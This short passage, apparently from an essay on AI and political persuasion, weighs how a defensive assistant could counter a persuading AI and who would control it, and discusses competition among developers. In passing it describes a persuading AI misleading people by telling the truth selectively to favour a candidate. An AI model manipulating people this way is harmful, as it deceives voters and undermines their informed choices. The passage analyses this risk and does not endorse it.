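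A defensive assistant would have to supply the arguments a persuader left out as well as check its facts, because a persuader could mislead people by telling the truth selectively. The assistant could do this for anyone who asked, but the people most in need of a second opinion might never ask. The developer could reach them by building the defensive assistant into the product they already use, but the developer would then control the assistant too. Page's hopeful scenario therefore depends on competition and transparency limiting any one company's influence over what AI tells people. A defensive assistant from a different company would protect people better, as long as that company did not favour the same candidate.
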